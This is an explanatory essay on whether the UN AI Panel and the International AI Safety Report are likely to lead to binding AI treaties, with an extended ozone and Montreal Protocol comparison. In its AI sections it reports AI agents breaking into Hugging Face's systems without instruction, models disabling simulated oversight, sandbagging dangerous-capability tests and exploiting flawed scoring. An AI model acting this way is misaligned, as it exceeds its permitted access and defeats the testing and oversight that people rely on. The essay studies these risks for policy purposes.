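# Do International Scientific Assessments of AI Risk Lead to Binding Rules?

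## What is a scientific assessment, and what counts as a binding rule?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025 to review the science of artificial intelligence and report on it to governments. Its 40 experts come from every region of the world and serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries. The UN Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. In the UN Panel's press release, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to use the evidence "to act together, and without delay". Five days after the report was published, governments met in Geneva for a first UN dialogue on how to govern AI.

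Whether a scientific assessment makes a binding international treaty on AI more likely depends largely on what the terms mean. "Findings" can mean anything from a measured harm to a guess about the next decade, and "treaty" can mean a text that sets no limits. People who call a scientific report the precursor of a treaty may think that it helps bring one about, or only that reports tend to come first.

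### Scientific assessments

A scientific assessment is a structured review for governments in which appointed experts judge the state of the evidence on a question without doing new research. The UN Panel's report and the older International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) both fit this description. In the Safety Report, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) synthesised the evidence on general-purpose AI with help from more than 100 experts.

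A US National Academies committee that compared eight environmental assessments in 2007 defined assessments as "collective, deliberative processes" in which experts review and synthesise knowledge for decision-makers. Under this definition, an assessment does not have to produce a report, and some never do. The committee thought that discussions between experts and officials could affect decisions as much as any text.

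Unlike a research paper, a scientific assessment judges a whole body of research. For example, one labour-market study found that employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another found effects near zero in Denmark. Without adding data, the UN Panel compared the two results, took the gap as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, and judged that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

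A survey of experts also differs from an assessment. The researchers who run it collect and count individual opinions, and no respondent has to defend an estimate against a better-informed colleague, so disagreement shows up as a spread of numbers. The experts who write an assessment have to argue until they have a text they can publish together, but that text shows less of their disagreement. Members of the UN Panel affirm their "broad" agreement with the report and need not endorse every point in it. A survey would have recorded who dissented and by how much.

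People who sign an open letter choose to do so themselves, and they endorse a short text that somebody else wrote, often one that makes a demand. In March 2023, for example, thousands signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, though nobody in government had asked them to. Experts who write a scientific assessment work under a mandate that limits what they can say. The General Assembly told the UN Panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and confined its work to the non-military domain, so the panel's conclusions will not cover AI weapons.

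Governments may also take part in an assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess climate science, has delegates from 195 member states approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. These summaries therefore indicate something about what governments will tolerate. The UN Panel's report does not, because no government approves its text.

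Assessments are also common. *Experts Assessing Experts* (Local NPR for the Cape, Coast & Islands, 2019) puts the output of the US National Research Council alone at more than 200 a year, though most of these answer domestic questions that nobody expected to lead to a treaty.

### Four things that experts may agree on

Talk of a scientific consensus on AI risk usually leaves out what the consensus is about. Experts may agree on any of four claims:

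1. A mechanism exists by which the harm could come about.
2. The harm has already occurred.
3. Future harm will be of a certain size.
4. Governments or companies should respond in a certain way.

Scientists can agree that a harm is real, or on how AI contributes to it, without agreeing on how large the risk is. On biological weapons, the UN Panel reports studies in which AI progressively lowers the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy an engineered pathogen. These studies describe a mechanism, but the Panel's members write that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, people can agree that the harm is real without a forecast, because the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 such images and videos in 2025.

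A single incident can raise all four. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Panel made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, which it announced in September under the title *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That the breach happened is an observation. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, offered a mechanism in which an agent had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. On the size of the risk, the Panel's members did not predict severe loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, but they also refused to treat their uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable. On the response, they pointed to incident reporting, independent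 scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, and said that these may not be enough.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accept that the event happened but reject much of the Panel's account of it. They argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and so favoured computational fixes over corporate liability. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since the Panel's announcement gives neglected cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson before it turns to how developers train agents. But the difference matters for rule-making, because people who agree that the incident was serious can still want different rules. Those who blame the training method will want limits on how companies build agents, while those who blame the company may think existing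 liability law is enough.

The list has a rough counterpart in environmental assessment. *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, by a National Academies committee, separates process assessments (what is changing, and why), impact assessments (what the consequences are) and response assessments (what people can do about it). The IPCC's three working groups follow much the same division. The match with the list is loose because a process assessment covers both the mechanism and whether the change is under way. But the committee's view of what decision-makers need still applies: they can't judge how important it is to respond from a process assessment alone, and need an impact assessment to answer the "so what?" question.

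Evidence about AI tends to come late. The UN Panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because policymakers need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. The panel also counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but describes the evidence that any of them works in practice as thin.

### From declaration to binding rule

Binding rules are obligations that states accept under international law, usually by treaty. National and regional laws fall outside this definition, however strict. For example, the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents. The UN Panel would class that requirement as "hard law", but it does not oblige states outside the EU to require such reports.

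The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the standard definition of a treaty, from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties: "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". Whether a text is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. Governments usually call a text a declaration when they want to state aims without taking on duties, but the 1984 Joint Declaration of the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong was a treaty.

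| Step | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments state aims, usually without legal duties | The Rio Declaration of 1992, on environment and development |
| Voluntary commitment | A government or company promises conduct that it remains free to change | The risk thresholds that leading AI developers set for their own models |
| Framework convention | States agree on aims, institutions and procedures, and leave specific limits to later agreements | The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, 1985 |
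| Protocol | States add specific obligations in a later treaty under the framework convention | The Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Signature | A state endorses the text, in most cases subject to ratification | The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 and never ratified it |
| Ratification | A state formally consents to the treaty's obligations | The United States ratified the UN climate convention in October 1992 |
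| Entry into force | The treaty becomes law for the states that have consented | The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entered into force in January 1980 |

A treaty goes through signature, ratification and entry into force, and a framework convention and its protocol go through these stages separately. States can also consent to a treaty in different ways. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, lists definitive signature, ratification, acceptance, approval and accession, and a state that joins late usually uses accession. Years can pass between the stages. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took more than ten years to enter into force, and a companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, still has not entered into force.

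A forecast that "a treaty on AI" will exist by some date is nearly meaningless unless the forecaster specifies which step in treaty-making it refers to. A framework convention could enter into force and legally bind its parties without limiting what anybody may build. Predicting such a convention is very different from predicting a protocol that limits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and a scientific assessment might be much more relevant to one prediction than to the other.

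A treaty binds only its parties, so it also matters which states join. According to the UN Panel, the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China holds 15%. If neither ratified a treaty, 90% of that computing power would be outside its rules, even if a hundred other states joined.

### Three senses of "precursor"

An assessment published before a treaty is a precursor in the narrow sense that it came first, but people who use the word generally mean more than that.

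They may mean that governments agreed to rules partly because of the assessment, and would have been less likely to do so without it. Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, leans this way in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), citing climate and biodiversity as evidence that a body that balances scientific credibility with political legitimacy can spur collective action. This causal claim is hard to establish. The National Academies committee called it virtually impossible to separate an assessment's effect on a decision from that of economic analysis and of social and political pressure. Researchers therefore look at properties that plausibly make an assessment more effective, such as whether scientists find it credible, whether the parties find it fair, and whether it reaches decision-makers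 in a usable form and at a useful time.

People who say that assessments lead to binding rules may instead mean that assessments are necessary, so that no treaty is made without one, even if some assessments produce no treaty. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) takes this position. It calls shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for past progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, and adds that such understanding does not guarantee cooperation. But cases that had both shared understanding and progress cannot show that the progress required the understanding. Testing the general claim requires looking for binding rules that states made without a prior assessment, and arms control is the obvious place to look.

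In the weakest sense of "lead to", an assessment is a sign that rules may follow but does not cause them, as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm. This could happen if the same worry moves governments both to commission an assessment and, later, to negotiate. There is some reason to suspect it with AI, since governments commissioned the Safety Report at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, when they were already worried. In that case the report would be evidence of their concern, and a forecaster could learn something from it even if no minister read it.

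An assessment could also, in principle, be necessary for a treaty without helping forecasters predict one. Every treaty needs diplomats, for example, but their existence doesn't help predict a treaty because they are there whether or not one is coming. An assessment's value as a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the assessment when a treaty is on the way divided by the probability of seeing it when none is.

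Ozone depletion and climate change are the usual comparisons because in both cases governments had international scientific assessments of a cross-border hazard and wrote a framework convention with a protocol under it. Both cases are well documented, and writers on AI panels, including Oweke and Pouget and colleagues, tend to compare the new bodies with the IPCC.

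## What do the two AI assessments agree on?

The two AI bodies are only partly comparable to the IPCC. Governments requested both AI assessments and helped choose the experts, but they do not approve what the experts write. Agreement between the two reports is therefore agreement among scientists, and how well it predicts future rules depends on which claims the reports share and how the scientists reached them.

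### How each body works

The Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The UK government (2025), as host, commissioned the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it and agreed to supply the secretariat until the participating countries find the report a long-term home. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Shorter updates, such as the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) on managing risk, come out between editions.

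For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped topics from the first edition, such as bias, privacy and copyright, and left the wider social effects of AI to bodies such as the UN Panel. A team of more than 30 people wrote the text.

Governments take part as advisers through an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member, and many of the nominees are officials. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, updated in July 2025, lists Canada's chief science adviser, France's national coordinator for AI and a director general from Türkiye's industry ministry. It also lists a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, though the 2026 edition's list of countries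 omits the United States.

None of these advisers can block a sentence. Under the procedures the UK government published for the first edition, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the scope, the writing team and the wording. If the advisers cannot agree, the chair decides, and any who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. The authors are not allowed to recommend policies.

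The UN Panel has a broader mandate because the whole General Assembly created it by consensus. In its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly asked for 40 members, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and none employed by the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed everyone on the Secretary-General's proposed list, over US objections that the Inquirer reported. The members' term ends on 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

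Members serve in a personal capacity, but diplomats do not always see them that way. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine abstained when the Assembly voted on the appointments and expressed "serious reservations" about an expert Russia had nominated. Another delegate urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and managing differences of opinion.

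The Panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which it presents at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. It can also issue thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed, and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own, but asked the Secretary-General to find a secretariat within existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute.

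Because of the ban on military subjects, members of the Panel treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside their mandate when it concerns the military domain. They therefore assess terrorists' use of AI to make a pathogen but not a state's use of it. Any treaty on biological weapons and AI would have to deal with both.

In its FAQ, the UN addresses whether the Panel's work will lead to binding international regulation. It answers that the Panel has no regulatory role and will not make rules or tell governments what to do. That is true, but it does not settle the question, because the IPCC does not make rules either and many people still credit it with helping to bring about treaties.

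### Why neither text commits a government

The UK government said it had modelled the Safety Report's principles on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but it did not copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The General Assembly did not impose such approval on the UN Panel either. Some proposals would have given others more power over the text. For example, before the Assembly decided, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a council that could revise and approve the Panel's reports by a two-thirds vote.

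A government can welcome either AI report and later reject any sentence in it without contradicting itself. This is harder with an IPCC summary, because the government's own delegate accepted each sentence. Both AI reports carry notices that they do not represent the views of any government.

In exchange, the experts can write quickly and bluntly. The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Delegates going through the text sentence by sentence would probably have needed much longer, and they might have cut some of the sentences about companies and surveillance.

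### What the two reports find

The table below compares the findings on five subjects. Its last column shows which kinds of claim both groups accept: mechanism, occurrence, size or response.

| Subject | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 | What both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capabilities | Capabilities are improving rapidly but unevenly. By 2030 progress could stall, continue or speed up sharply | Progress has not slowed and may be accelerating | Part of the mechanism. Faster progress is not itself a harm |
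| Misuse | Criminals use AI for fraud and blackmail, and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks. Developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons | Criminals use AI in cyberattacks, and sexual deepfakes of women and children are spreading. AI lowers the expertise that an engineered pathogen demands | Mechanism and occurrence for crime and cyberattacks. Mechanism only for biological weapons |
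| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood | Nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and the risk grows as agents gain autonomy | Mechanism only |
| State of safeguards | Safeguards are improving, but users can still get round them. Most risk management is voluntary | Safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. Companies largely design the tests of their own models | Mechanism, and a little of the response: both groups see value in incident reporting |
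| Quality of evidence | Strong for some present harms. For future risks it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory | Uneven, and mostly from rich, English-speaking countries | That nobody can yet state the size of the future harm |

The two assessments do not agree on the size of the risk in any row of the table, and size is what a government would most want to know before accepting a costly limit. They are most definite about things that people have already measured.

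Both groups use the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete alone, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, to assess capabilities. Bengio and colleagues reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Bengio and colleagues' evidence stopped in December 2025, and agents have gone far beyond that level since. The UN Panel, which had newer data, gave a doubling time of four to seven months. It also reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

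Much changed on cyberattacks in the five months between the reports. In February, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In July, the UN Panel reported that developers had restricted access to the models best at finding such flaws. With help from advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. These figures are good evidence that AI can find flaws and that this helps defenders. However, they do not measure the damage done by attackers, and the Panel did not claim to know whether the balance between attackers and defenders had shifted.

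The two assessments differ most in tone on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that AI systems did not pose immediate loss of control risks. Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, for instance, but they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Some experts find the scenario implausible, while others think that human extinction is possible. Bengio and colleagues traced the dispute to different expectations about future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. The UN Panel put more stress on the current lack of any scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and wrote that evidence of violations is accumulating.

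These positions are compatible, because today's systems may be too weak to escape control even though nobody knows how to control stronger ones. But the two reports give different impressions of how urgent the problem is.

The UN Panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions. They include biological misuse, the labour market, AI's effect on economy-wide productivity, its environmental footprint, its supply chain, its influence on culture and society, and whether governance instruments work. Loss of control is not on the list. The omission may mean little, since the Panel offers these subjects only as examples, but it is odd given how much uncertainty its members express about loss of control elsewhere.

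The UN Panel goes further than Bengio and colleagues on how to respond, although the General Assembly told it not to prescribe policy. Bengio and colleagues describe options and trade-offs. The panel writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that rapid international work on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. The panel, itself a UN body, also calls a UN-based platform for talks between governments, scientists and AI developers a promising option.

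None of this is a call for a treaty. The UN Panel describes a balanced approach as a mix of hard law and soft law. Its examples of hard law are all measures a government could take domestically: binding legislation, sectoral regulation and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups argue that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to gather. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act early may entrench rules that are ineffective or even harmful. Waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel gives more weight to the danger of waiting.

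Part of the delay is ordinary, because people have to use a system before researchers can study the consequences, and the studies take time. The UN Panel also describes causes more particular to AI. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Models get nearly perfect scores on a growing number of standard tests, which then no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models have memorised answers from their training data. Others can recognise that they are being tested and may then perform worse on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities, in which case more testing may not produce better evidence.

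Pouget and colleagues consider AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more tied up in rivalry between states. If so, governments that wait for the kind of evidence that exists on climate change may wait a long time.

The UN Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests ways to gather evidence faster. Evaluators could replace quizzes with tests that require an agent to carry out a task. Researchers could examine how models work internally for signs of dangerous behaviour. Developers and governments could monitor systems after release and collect incident reports. All of these measures cost money, and most need the cooperation of the companies that build the models.

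Another option is an if-then commitment, in which a company or government promises to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, highlights such commitments in a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report. The level is hard to set. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still hard to say at what point an AI system would be likely enough to undermine human control to warrant mandatory measures.

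A framework convention has a similar logic, since it postpones the limits until states know more. In that sense, the dilemma is an argument for starting a treaty early. But a government that does not want a treaty can also accurately quote both reports on how thin the evidence is.

### The September 2026 brief

The UN Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, responds to sudden evidence from the Hugging Face breach. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own, with no human directing the individual steps. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and wider research. The Panel published it as an advance unedited version on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

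They concluded that more capable systems with misaligned goals may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. They explained that training can produce such goals, for example when a system learns to exploit flaws in how developers score it. In their view, the fact that the companies stopped the activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

The Panel's members gave no probability or date for severe loss of control, and they presented the practices of other high-risk industries as options, not recommendations. The brief therefore adds an observation to the claim about mechanism but does not change the claim about the size of the risk.

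How much the incident changes depends on what people mean by loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues used the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The companies stopped the agents, so the summer's events fall well short of that. The brief's definition, which the UN repeated in its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, depends only on whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. Agents that break into another company's systems without instructions come much closer to meeting that definition.

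The most relevant finding for international rules may be a modest one by the Panel's members, that a failure in one company's AI can spread to other companies and countries, and that nobody sees enough incidents alone to spot every pattern. This gives states a reason to share incident reports, even if severe loss of control never happens. The members also suggest that AI safety is perhaps becoming a question of collective security, and no longer only one of how companies are run. One incident inside the systems of two companies is little support for that larger claim.

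### How independent is the agreement?

A second assessment adds most to the first when its authors could easily have reached a different conclusion. Several links between the two bodies make disagreement less likely here.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he said, as a researcher and not as chair, that countries have a rational interest in reaching an international agreement on AI. He did not expect that year's summit in India to produce treaties.

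Three other members of the UN Panel appear in the author list of the 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the report's advisory panel. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

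The UN Panel's July report also cites the February Safety Report as a source for the evidence dilemma, for the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the judgement that existing governance instruments are insufficient. The agreement on these points is therefore partly repetition. The three conditions that Bengio saw in the Hugging Face breach closely match the three factors in the Safety Report's chapter on loss of control.

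The two groups also read much of the same research, as is true of any two assessments of one subject. Their agreement shows that different people judged the same evidence in a similar way, but it adds no new evidence.

There are reasons not to discount the UN Panel's report too heavily. Thirty-six of its 40 members are not among the Safety Report's authors. Some come from countries that nominated nobody to the Safety Report's advisory panel, including Russia, Iran and Pakistan, while two come from the United States and two from China. The Safety Report's chair can settle a dispute alone, but the UN Panel's text needed broad agreement among its 40 members. The Panel also used evidence from 2026 that Bengio and colleagues could not have seen.

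The overlap matters most for loss of control, where the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement and Bengio has led both groups, so the UN Panel's view there is a partial second opinion. It matters least for claims anybody can check, such as test scores or the number of bugs fixed in a browser.

### What is due in 2027

The July report was preliminary, and the UN Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. That report will go to the second Global Dialogue, which the panel expects to take place in New York in May. Before then, its members may issue more briefs, possibly on AI and the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The brief on governance instruments would help most with the question of binding rules, because there is so little evidence that any of these instruments work.

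The General Assembly decided that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations in 2027 for governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN member states on digital cooperation. The understandings would be a declaration at most, but because governments would have to negotiate the wording themselves, the text would show which of the Panel's findings they are willing to repeat.

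The Safety Report has a less formal schedule than the UN Panel. If its third edition follows the timing of the first two, it would appear early in 2027, a few months before the UN Panel's report. The two reports would then cover almost the same evidence.

In its 82nd session, the General Assembly may also use the review of the Compact to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms. By then the Panel will have published one preliminary and one full report, and its members will have more than a year left to serve.

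## Did scientific agreement come before the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol, which 24 nations and the European Commission signed on 16 September 1987, limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It is probably the favourite example of people who expect scientific assessments to lead to binding rules. In the popular account, governments acted after scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the policy institute IISD, gives this account and lists the US ban on certain aerosol sprays among the responses to the discovery, although the ban dates from 1978.

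Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, remembered the order of events differently in his Senate committee testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. He said that the arguments for controls had rested on "unproven scientific theories" throughout the talks, but he also called an accepted common body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution". Both statements can be true if scientists had agreed on some claims by 1987 but not on others.

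### From a hypothesis to a framework convention

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A thin layer of it, ten to fifty kilometres up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents from the 1930s onwards. They seemed ideal because they are stable, cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable.

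In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation splits them and frees chlorine. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already proposed that free chlorine there would destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. Molina and Rowland took their case to the press, warning that a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States.

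Several governments restricted CFCs before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. American consumers moved even earlier, and the US market for CFC sprays collapsed before there was any regulation, as Benedick told the American Physical Society in 2001. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) partly credits companies such as SC Johnson, which switched to other propellants and advertised against CFCs. US agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also acted, but most of the rest of Europe did not.

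In the 1977 Clean Air Act, Congress had meanwhile authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency did not have to prove that the substance did either.

Forecasts of ozone loss then fell. According to *International Regime Formation*, Rowlands's doctoral thesis on the politics of ozone up to 1991, in 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of 16.5%, but in 1984 it expected only 2–4%. A committee of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) lowered its estimates similarly. Political interest fell as the estimates did, even in Washington, and early in 1985 two Belgian scientists called the threat distant enough to allow time for more study.

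Governments kept working on a treaty even as the estimated danger shrank. UNEP's governing council decided in 1981 to prepare a framework convention, and representatives of about twenty countries began discussing it in Stockholm in January 1982. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. Growing alarm among scientists therefore cannot explain the timing. The convention's modest content explains more. Its parties promised to cooperate on research, observation and the exchange of information, and the text named CFCs only in an annex, as one of many substances that might affect ozone. In a separate resolution encouraging work on a protocol, delegates described the link between CFCs and ozone loss only as a possibility.

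Scientific assessments were also frequent in these years. UNEP's committee reported almost annually. The US academy, the British environment ministry and the European Commission all published reviews, and more than 100 scientists contributed to a 1982 international assessment of the stratosphere. For most of a decade, a new assessment was not a sign that binding limits were close.

### What the negotiators knew

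In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that early-spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen to about 40% below its 1960s level. No model had predicted such a loss. US satellites had recorded it too, but the computers that processed the data were programmed to discard readings so far outside the expected range.

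The discovery of the ozone hole probably did not prompt the decision to negotiate a protocol. Delegates in Vienna had already encouraged one in March, and UNEP's council adopted a timetable for it in the month the British paper appeared. The discovery may still have affected how quickly governments moved and how much they were willing to accept.

The main scientific text available to the negotiators was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a NASA-coordinated assessment that came out in 1986. About 150 scientists from 11 countries, none from the Soviet Union, worked on its three volumes, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. According to its *Introduction and Science Summary*, they drafted the chapters at more than 30 small meetings between November 1984 and May 1985, and 32 people spent a week in Switzerland that July reviewing the drafts. The sponsors were three US agencies, the World Meteorological Organization,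 UNEP, the West German research ministry and the Commission of the European Communities, whose member governments would soon argue over some of the science.

The assessors reported near-unanimity that ozone at a height of 40 kilometres would fall if CFC releases continued at the 1980 rate, with every model in every scenario predicting a drop of 40% or more. Most ozone lies lower than that, however, and the effect on total ozone was much less clear. Models that treat the atmosphere as a single column of air predicted an eventual loss of 5–8%, and models that include latitude predicted about 9%. One exercise that varied the uncertain chemical inputs produced an estimate of 5.7%, plus or minus 5.4 percentage points.

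These totals also depended on other gases, because carbon dioxide and methane tend to raise ozone while CFCs lower it. Assuming plausible increases in those gases, the assessors projected that ozone would fall by less than 3% over 70 years if CFC emissions grew by up to 1.5% a year. If emissions grew by 3% a year, ozone would fall by 10% in the same period, and the loss would still be accelerating.

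This conditional forecast was probably the most useful part of the assessment for negotiators because it linked something governments could control to an amount of harm. Neither of the two AI assessments has an equivalent, such as an estimate of how much the risk would fall if developers trained fewer or smaller models.

Ozone measurements gave the negotiators little help. The assessors found hardly any support for a statistically significant trend in total global ozone between 1970 and 1983. Thirteen ground stations had recorded an ozone decline in the middle stratosphere that matched the models, but the result was sensitive to how analysts allowed for particles in the air. The assessors wrote only that the Antarctic losses were "presently the subject of further analysis". They also reported that their models underestimated the ozone already present above 35 kilometres by 30–50%, which limited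 confidence in the forecasts.

Benedick adds that the models predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. The available measurements showed less ultraviolet radiation reaching the ground. He says most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

When formal negotiations opened in December 1986, researchers still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, and others blamed air movements that carried ozone-poor air into the region. A US expedition to Antarctica that August had effectively ruled out a third theory, based on the solar cycle, but Rowlands shows that its results left supporters of the other two equally convinced of their own explanations.

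Scientists came closer to agreeing on the effects of different rules. In April 1987, UNEP brought modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare their predictions under various strategies for controlling CFCs. The modellers increasingly agreed that continued emissions could cause significant ozone depletion. Rowlands reports a view, based partly on an interview with a British official, that this emerging agreement helped make European negotiators more receptive to regulation.

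### What scientists established after the signature

The protocol that governments signed in September covered eight chemicals. Industrial countries agreed to halve their consumption of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers.

While diplomats settled the last compromises in Montreal, scientists were flying research aircraft from Chile into the ozone hole. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Research Overview* of the expedition, some of the most compelling evidence came from a flight on 16 September, the day of the signing. Its instruments showed ozone falling where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction that destroys ozone, was rising. On 23 August, the aircraft had found high chlorine monoxide but no matching drop in ozone.

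Evidence against chlorine was already growing. On 10 September, *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone* (1987), a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reported such evidence from measurements made the year before. But the 1987 expedition's first public summary, which is among NOAA's *Publications* from the mission, is dated 30 September. In their end-of-mission statement, *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)* (1989), the scientists called their findings preliminary and said they would normally have taken months or years to disclose them.

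The expedition scientist Adrian Tuck gives an account that conflicts with this order. In a recollection hosted by NOAA, he says the results had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting. Some delegates may have heard informal news from Chile, but the decisive flight took place on the day governments signed, so it could not have influenced what they had agreed. The results could have had more effect on ratification and later revisions of the treaty.

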